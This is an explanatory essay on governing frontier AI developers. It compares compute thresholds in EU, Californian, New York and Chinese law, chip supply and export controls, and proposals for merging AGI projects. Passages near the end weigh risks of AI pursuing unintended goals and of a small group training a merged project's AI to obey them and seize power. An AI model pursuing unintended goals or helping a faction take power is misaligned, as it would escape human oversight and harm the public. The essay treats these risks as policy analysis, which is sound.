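A law can bind developers that would never sign a voluntary agreement, but lawmakers have to decide which developers it covers. If it covers everyone, small developers bear a cost out of proportion to the danger they pose. A $1 million yearly audit would take a tenth of the budget of a developer that spends $10 million a year, but a ten-thousandth of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. If the law covers only the current leaders, it soon goes out of date. Of the ten developers whose models were within a year of the best one in September 2026, four did not exist before 2023.

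Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen compute thresholds. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, and for years the models with the most compute were also the most capable. China instead checks most models that companies offer to the public, whatever their size.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation.

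The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the developer must also evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission has some discretion on both sides of the threshold. A developer above it can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to count, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for example because of its test results or because at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

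These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amendment in May 2026 postponed the rules for AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027 or later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time.

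The Commission may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act can cover models a company never releases, so the unit may also have to examine models that outsiders don't know about.

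### Who signed the EU's code of practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice on how developers can comply with the Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not a legal presumption that they comply, which only official technical standards can provide. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

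In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, and xAI for one chapter.

| Position | Developers within a year of the best model | Examples of others |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | none |
| Publicly refused | Meta | none |
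| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines, Z.ai | ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Two weeks later, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It supported that chapter but objected to the copyright rules.

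Only four of the ten developers near the frontier have accepted the safety chapter. The other six must still obey the Act if they offer a covered model in the EU, but the Commission must judge each one's methods separately. Many of the 21 full signatories are small companies, such as France's Pleias, whose models are far below the threshold for systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters little for them.

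### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and the companies that control it or that it controls had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

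Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months they must send the state a summary of any such risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

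The revenue test exempts small companies, but it can also exempt well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion but sells nothing, could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and still not count as a large frontier developer, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. This exemption doesn't extend to xAI, because the test combines its revenue with SpaceX's.

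New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer differently, by spending of more than $100 million on computing power, and covered some models produced by distillation for more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that its duties were too vague. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they bring the act close to California's law.

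*S. 8828*, the New York State Senate's amended text, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It no longer mentions distilled models, although distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a new developer to catch up. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay for the office that supervises them, so each pays less as the law covers more developers. The law exempts academic research at the state's universities and Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computers for them.

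| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the full duties | none | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

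The fines differ more than the duties do. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year could pay $900 million in the EU but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The bad publicity from a violation probably deters a frontier developer more than the American fines do.

California's lawmakers expected their thresholds to become outdated. They wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

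### Registration in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. China has no compute threshold, but the rules exempt research and models that the public in mainland China can't use.

A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 questions to test what the model generates. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Most of the banned content is political, violent, discriminatory or otherwise illegal, so a model can pass without anyone examining whether it could escape human control.

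By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. Registration therefore didn't keep the number of providers small. It also has an advantage over the European and American laws, because it covers a newcomer from its first public release, however little computing power the newcomer used. But every small company must go through the process before launch. Registration also applies only to public services, so it doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally, whereas California's quarterly summaries do.

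### Federal law in the United States

Small developers have reason to want one national law, since complying with many state laws costs them nearly as much as it costs a large company. But a weak federal law that overrode state laws would leave all developers with fewer duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

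Members of both parties have since drafted compromises. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft, made public in September, that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December, so state laws remained the main binding US rules written for frontier developers.

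### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked in four steps:

1. They projected the total computing power used for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which makes (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1.
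2. They assumed that 40 per cent of this power goes into training models that developers release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027.
3. They gave the year's largest model a random share of the training compute, between 5 and 50 per cent.
4. They divided the compute among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In that period, models in each size range received roughly a tenth as much compute in total as models ten times larger.

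The largest model's share of all training compute reflects how many developers can compete to build the largest models. If one model takes half of the compute, at most two developers can build one that size, compared with up to 20 if it takes 5 per cent. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the share and the other uncertain inputs. The table gives the median cumulative number of models and, in brackets, the range containing 90 per cent of results.

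| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true figure fell within the predicted 90 per cent range. This is weaker support than a successful prediction of unseen data would be, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

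Epoch AI based its own projection on spending on the largest training run, the price of chips and the number of notable models. It expects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to grow faster than Kumar and Manning do. Its middle estimate is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, compared with their 24 and 47. For the start of 2030, Epoch's estimates range from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

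Epoch AI's latest count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP fits Kumar and Manning's forecast well. Its list has 33 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and the forecast rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025. The list is too old to test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. Only Grok-3 and probably Claude Opus 4 on the list exceed 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch's separate estimate for Grok 4 adds a third. Most developers now keep their training compute secret, so the true number is probably higher.

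These forecasts are for the number of models, but the laws place duties on developers. The 33 models came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that rate, 165 models would come from 60 developers, but the existing developers may release more models instead. The EU would not have to supervise all 165, since some will never reach the European market and others will be obsolete. A company that modifies another company's model could add to the total, although under the Commission's guidelines it counts as a new provider only if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. Even so, 36 people would have trouble evaluating a large fraction of 165 models.

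### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Lawmakers could instead cover every new model that uses at least a set fraction of the largest model's compute, which Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold. In their middle forecast, a threshold of one tenth would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The 90 per cent range is wide, at 6 to 35 models, but a regulator could plan for it more easily than for a total that keeps growing.

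The threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. By Epoch's estimates, it would cover GPT-5 but not Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

A model is no less dangerous after a rival builds a bigger one, but a moving threshold can stop covering it. At fivefold growth a year, training compute at the frontier rises tenfold in about 17 months. If the largest model today could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer could build an equally large one a year and a half later and face no duties. A moving threshold therefore suits rules meant to find new dangers, such as tests for abilities that no earlier model had, while a fixed threshold suits dangers that are just as serious when more developers can produce them.

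A moving threshold is also less predictable. A developer might plan a training run that the law covers, then find before release that a rival's larger model has raised the threshold and the law no longer applies. Regulators could reduce this problem by updating the threshold on a fixed date each year.

### Why training compute misses capable models

Any threshold based on training compute becomes less accurate as methods improve. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same ability, an ability that first took C FLOP will take

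C / g^t

after t years. Epoch AI cites estimates of g between 1.8 and 5.3. An ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would therefore take between 3.6 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. The lower figure is less than BigScience used for BLOOM in 2022.

This has already happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which outperforms GPT-4 although its training compute was a little over half the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. The Commission could still designate it, but California has no such power.

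Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. For Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters, an answer that takes a million tokens of reasoning needs

2 × (4.1 × 10^10) × 10^6 ≈ 8.2 × 10^16 FLOP

which is less than a hundred-millionth of what it took to train the model. A user could let it reason a hundred times longer, and solve harder problems, without changing the number that the law measures. California and New York do count later rounds of training, including reinforcement learning, but not the computing power that people use to run the finished model.

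Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that lawmakers regulate companies instead of models, for instance by how much they spend on AI research. A spending threshold would cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence before it had any revenue, and would not depend on how a developer divides its computing power. But it could miss a small team that catches up cheaply. Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the danger, but a developer can run them only once the model exists, and their results are easier to dispute than a compute or spending figure. A sensible law would probably use compute or spending to decide who must run tests, and the results to decide what they must do next.

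### Supervising the suppliers of chips

Governments can also regulate the companies that supply developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this is practical: large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count chips, and very few companies can make them.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Even if countless tiny companies supplied the rest, the effective number of chip designers would be less than 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8, compared with about seven developers on Epoch's 10^25 FLOP list. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company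 ASML can build.

A regulator could require these few suppliers to record who buys large numbers of chips, and require cloud companies to check who rents them. That would reveal a new developer before it had released anything, even if nobody had heard of it. The method works best for the largest training runs. Epoch AI puts the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of that. At 40 per cent, a three-month training run needs roughly these numbers of chips:

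| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100 chips for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,900 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 |

A supplier could hardly miss an order for 160,000 chips. But 1,900 chips would cost about $45 million to $90 million at Epoch's prices of $24,000 to $48,000 a chip, including servers and networking, and a company could buy them in small lots or rent them from several clouds.

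### How export controls have worked

The United States already uses its influence over suppliers to limit China's access to chips. In October 2022 it banned sales of Nvidia's fastest AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly to stay within the limits. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of the H800 to China too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20.

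American policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that would have capped chip sales to most countries and controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew them in May. It had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but allowed them again in August in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

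Smuggling has also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more than 70 times the number of chips needed for the Kimi K2.5 run in the table. Smugglers typically buy servers through companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then send them to China. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Buyers can also deceive manufacturers. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese customer.

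The controls probably still slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The gap between Chinese and American models averages seven months, and nobody knows how large it would be without the controls. But the controls have not kept the number of strong Chinese developers down, since four of the ten developers whose models were within a year of the best were Chinese. The chip shortage also gave those developers a reason to find more efficient methods, which they then published.

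### The order to withdraw two models

Governments can also apply export controls directly to a developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for developers to give the government voluntary access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and had ruled out a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

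The order shows how quickly a government can act when dealing with one company. It required no compute threshold or new law, and the models were unavailable for 19 days. But a developer can't plan for a rule that officials apply case by case, and rivals can't tell whether they will be treated the same way. The department also couldn't have recalled open-weight models such as Moonshot's and DeepSeek's.

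### The risks of relying on a few suppliers

Whoever controls the supply of chips can decide who builds AI. A government could use that power to protect its favourite companies or punish a critic. The American government also takes a share of Nvidia's sales to China, which gives it a financial reason to approve them. Nvidia has invested in four of the six American developers near the frontier, so if it had to judge which customers were safe, it would be judging companies it partly owns and their competitors. Europe's public AI projects would be vulnerable too, because the Swiss, Italian and British supercomputers they use all run on Nvidia chips.

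Developers can reduce their dependence on Nvidia by using chips from Google or Amazon, but this changes little for a regulator as long as TSMC makes those chips too. A separate Chinese supply chain would change much more. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC can manufacture, although SMIC's methods are several years behind TSMC's. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The more often the United States uses its control over chips, the more China gains from making its own in factories where American officials have no authority.

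## One combined project or many separate ones

Governments could supervise AI development more easily if the leading developers merged. OpenAI promised in 2018 to work with a rival in certain circumstances, and others have since proposed national and international projects. The proposals differ on who would be in charge and what would happen to developers left outside.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

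In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It said that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Dario Amodei included this promise in a ranked list of safety demands that he gave Sam Altman before leaving OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, came closest to merging in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, asked Amodei to replace him and raised the idea of combining the two companies. Amodei turned down both, according to Xinzhiyuan's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), which cites Reuters.

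OpenAI's promise to step aside for a careful rival close to AGI was always easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. A company three weeks behind, as OpenAI was in September 2026, can also argue that it is just as likely as the leader to reach AGI first. If OpenAI had stepped aside then, eight other developers within a year of the lead would have continued, and none of them is known to have made such a promise.

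In April 2026, Altman published principles for OpenAI that left out the promise, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only "periods" of working with other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI still had the old charter on its website in June, so it has not openly withdrawn the promise.

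### A national project

A national project would bring a country's leading developers together under government control. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that a commission that advises the US Congress on China called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later.

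Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined such a project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, the companies to join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Close allies could take part, and other countries would get access to peaceful uses of the technology if they gave up building their own.

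The US government has so far not merged any AI companies. President Trump's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI. His order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all agreed to work with it, kept their own models and went on competing. Calls for the government to go further come from outside it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a dangerous technology can't be left to "oligarchs".

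### Projects shared between countries

About ten years ago Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested an AI laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre that European governments founded in 1954. Altman described a more extreme version to his staff in October 2026. He said the big AI companies could merge or do their research through one body, which would supply new models to cooperating countries. According to Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, Altman preferred an international body that enforces safety standards, and said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to support.

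CERN's members pay in proportion to national income and have one vote each. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A frontier AI project could hardly follow the publication rule, since publishing everything would let outsiders build the same system.

Most plans for a "CERN for AI" would add a public developer without removing any private ones. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a laboratory for European governments and partners such as Britain and Canada. It would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about as much as one data centre Amazon built for Anthropic. The European Commission has also compared much smaller efforts to CERN, including a €107 million pilot called RAISE that gives scientists shared computing power and data.

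In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would run it, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else, so it would have no competitors. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. They did not try to explain how governments would agree on the ban or enforce it.

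Governments once considered a similar monopoly for nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed because the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own them. Governments found inspection easier to accept than common ownership, and AI developers probably would too.

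Forethought, a research non-profit, has examined a more commercial model based on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat in 1964, with votes based on each member's investment. The American member began with 61 per cent, so the United States could lead without owning everything, and its share fell as other countries joined. A similar AI project could appeal to the American government more than a laboratory with equal votes, but countries with few votes might prefer to support their own developers.

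The leading companies could form an "AI cartel" without creating a new institution. They would stay separate but agree on how fast to develop AI and perhaps how to divide the profits. Each would be tempted to cheat, as members of the oil cartel OPEC often do by pumping more than their quotas, and competition law would almost certainly forbid the arrangement.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Who could join | What outsiders could do | Official support by early December 2026 |
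|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assist clause | The project closest to AGI | OpenAI | Keep competing | OpenAI's own promise, absent from its 2026 principles |
| National project | One government | Its companies, perhaps allies | Race against it, or accept its terms | A US commission backed the idea, but no merger has followed |
| CERN for AI | Member governments | Countries that pay | Usually keep competing | The EU funds small shared programmes |
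| MAGIC | Member governments | Countries that accept the ban | Build only narrow AI | None known |
| Intelsat model | A US-led coalition | Countries that invest | Depends on the treaty | None known |
| AI cartel | The companies | Leading companies | Compete against the group | None known |

### Less racing at home, perhaps more abroad

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, carefully compares one project with several. It first considers how merging companies would affect racing. Merged companies no longer need to cut corners to beat one another, and most formal race models suggest that fewer developers would mean less risk.

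Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit of merging projects could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project may race for promotion or computing power, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety if companies examine one another's models and customers can tell which are more reliable. These arguments depend on good regulation and well-informed customers, and neither is guaranteed.

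The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could increase the American lead and leave more time for caution. Suppose American developers need 12 months to reach AGI and Chinese developers need 19. A merger that made the Americans 50 per cent faster would cut their time to 12 / 1.5 = 8 months and increase their lead from seven months to 11.

China could respond by merging its own developers. If they also become 50 per cent faster, they finish in 19 / 1.5 ≈ 12.7 months, and the American lead falls to 4.7 months, less than before either side merged. In this example, a Chinese speed-up of only 27 per cent would cancel the American gain. Both sides would reach AGI sooner, with less time for safety work that can't be hurried, such as laboratory trials.

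The figures of 12 months and 50 per cent are invented. A merger might slow the Americans down, because large public projects can be bureaucratic and companies that no longer compete may innovate less. If China lacks the chips to speed up, the merger could lengthen the American lead after all. Even then, a government that created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

The original Manhattan Project continued after its race with Germany ended. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 the Allies had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience, and the others finished the weapon.

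A project without rivals can also be careless. NASA had no American competitor in human spaceflight in January 1986, yet it was under pressure to launch its shuttles more often. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers launched Challenger anyway, and all seven astronauts died.

Monopolies sometimes hold technology back, but their reasons may have little to do with the public good. In the 1930s an engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built a magnetic answering machine. AT&T shelved it because managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. A merged AI project would be free to slow down for safety, but its managers would still need a reason to.

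### One place to guard

A merged project would give attackers fewer targets, and its government could give it the best protection available. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their model weights to thieves in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent. A merged project with the same security as one company would reduce this to 10 per cent.

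Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. In this example, it would still be safer than the five companies unless these attacks raised its risk of theft above 41 per cent. But if the thief wants only the best model and one company is clearly ahead, only that company's 10 per cent risk matters, so even a modest increase in attacks would make merging worse. Merging is therefore better at keeping dangerous models away from criminals, who could use any of the five, than at protecting a lead over China.

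Strong secrecy also has a poor record against determined governments. The Manhattan Project had remote sites, censored mail and the full support of the US government, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. The companies might be able to afford it, given how much money they expect to make. But Anthropic has cited a judgement that no company can yet protect itself against the most capable state hackers. If only one site could ever receive enough protection, the case for merging would be much stronger.

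### Who would control it

Hadshar and Davidson object mainly that a merged project would have too much power. It would have more resources than any one company, and no competitor with the knowledge to expose its abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, since customers could not go elsewhere. Its leaders and the government would work closely together and become less able to restrain each other. At worst, a small group could secretly train the AI to obey them and use it to seize power.

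A dispute in early 2026 shows how separate companies can limit a government. Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agents to stop using Claude. Desmarais reports that OpenAI then signed its own military deal and that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. Anthropic could refuse because it was independent, whereas a national project could hardly have refused. Anthropic's supporters also had another product to buy. But the refusal had a limited effect because the government needed only one willing supplier.

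Rules could restrain a merged project. Several companies could adapt and sell its models, outsiders could inspect its risk assessments, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to stay in business, while a monopoly's leaders could persuade the government to change the rules, or ignore them once they had enough power.

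Gibbons compares the head of an AI company to an American president. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of the company can release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. With several companies, any of their heads could make a bad decision. A merged project would need only one decision to be good, but if one person made that decision, nobody could correct a mistake. A board of several governments would be safer in this respect, though slower.

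Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. Their answer depends partly on how they weigh the risk of dictatorship against the risk of disaster from AI that pursues goals its developers never intended, which they put below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of such a disaster by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the chance of disaster starts at 8 per cent, merging removes two points of risk and adds five. At 40 per cent, it removes ten and adds five, so someone who thinks disaster is that likely should reach the opposite conclusion.

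William MacAskill, also of Forethought, is more hopeful about a project that several countries control. In *An international project to develop AGI*, he tentatively finds the idea feasible and desirable, and offers a draft treaty that he admits is almost certainly wrong in its details. His view need not contradict that of his colleagues, because several governments could restrain one another in a way that one government and its own project could not.

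### Variety, customers and critics

Separate developers can also try different ways of making AI safe. If each of five approaches has an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent. A merged project could fund all five, but its leaders might back only one, as Japan did with logic programming in the 1980s. Separate companies don't guarantee variety either, since nearly all of them use similar designs and training data. And if one company finds a better approach, other companies' customers benefit only if it shares what it found.

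Researchers with other places to work can criticise their employer more freely. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he joined Anthropic, where he continued similar work. If the leading companies had merged, he could have stayed and argued or left frontier AI research. Such departures also produce new competitors, so the freedom to leave adds to the race between companies.

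### Whether several projects can last

Some supporters of merging think one project will win anyway, so governments should design it well in advance. One reason is cost. If customers will pay a total of R and each project costs C, then n equal projects can all cover their costs only if

R / n ≥ C

Suppose total revenue is $300 billion, split equally among projects that cost $80 billion each. Three projects would receive $100 billion each and make a profit, while four would receive $75 billion each and lose money. Rising costs therefore leave room for fewer projects, but not necessarily for only one. Competition also lowers prices, so the real number could be smaller.

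A leading project could also extend its lead by using its AI to improve the next one. In remarks first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told his staff that the first company to do this might become rich enough to deprive everyone else of computing power, or "melt" their chips. He called this outcome obviously bad. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an even larger change, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. In that case, having several projects beforehand would only have delayed the monopoly, and might have given it to the least careful project.

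Several projects protect the public only if they are close in strength. If one has 95 per cent of the world's AI computing power and another has 5 per cent, the effective number of projects is 1 / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.1. The smaller one might expose an abuse but could do little to stop it. In September 2026, six developers were within half a year of the best public model. This is a good sign, but the leaders may have stronger unreleased models.

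Governments could act to keep the leading AI developer from getting far ahead of its rivals. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the leader might have to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best one. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and better methods multiply its effect by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 9 to 26.5 a year, and a tenfold gap takes about eight to 13 months to open.

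At the recent pace, rivals that bought those weights would be at most about a year behind. Ten developers are already that close, so the rule would matter mainly if the leader sped up. If AI made research ten times faster, the same tenfold gap could open in about a month, and selling older models would keep rivals much closer. But the weights could also reach criminals, so every buyer would need strong security.

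### Designs in between

Governments could keep several developers but put them under one safety rule. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of requiring every company to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This would remove the reward for training a dangerous model first, while customers and employees could still choose between companies. The rule would need inspectors with the power to enforce it. The IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993 but could only refer the matter to the United Nations, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

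The companies are preparing a much weaker version themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support independent evaluators who work inside each developer and set rules for reporting incidents. Long reports that the three companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or pay others to do it. Hassabis had called for a standards body in July (Deutscher 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

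Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Those tools would be useful whether there were one combined project or many separate ones.

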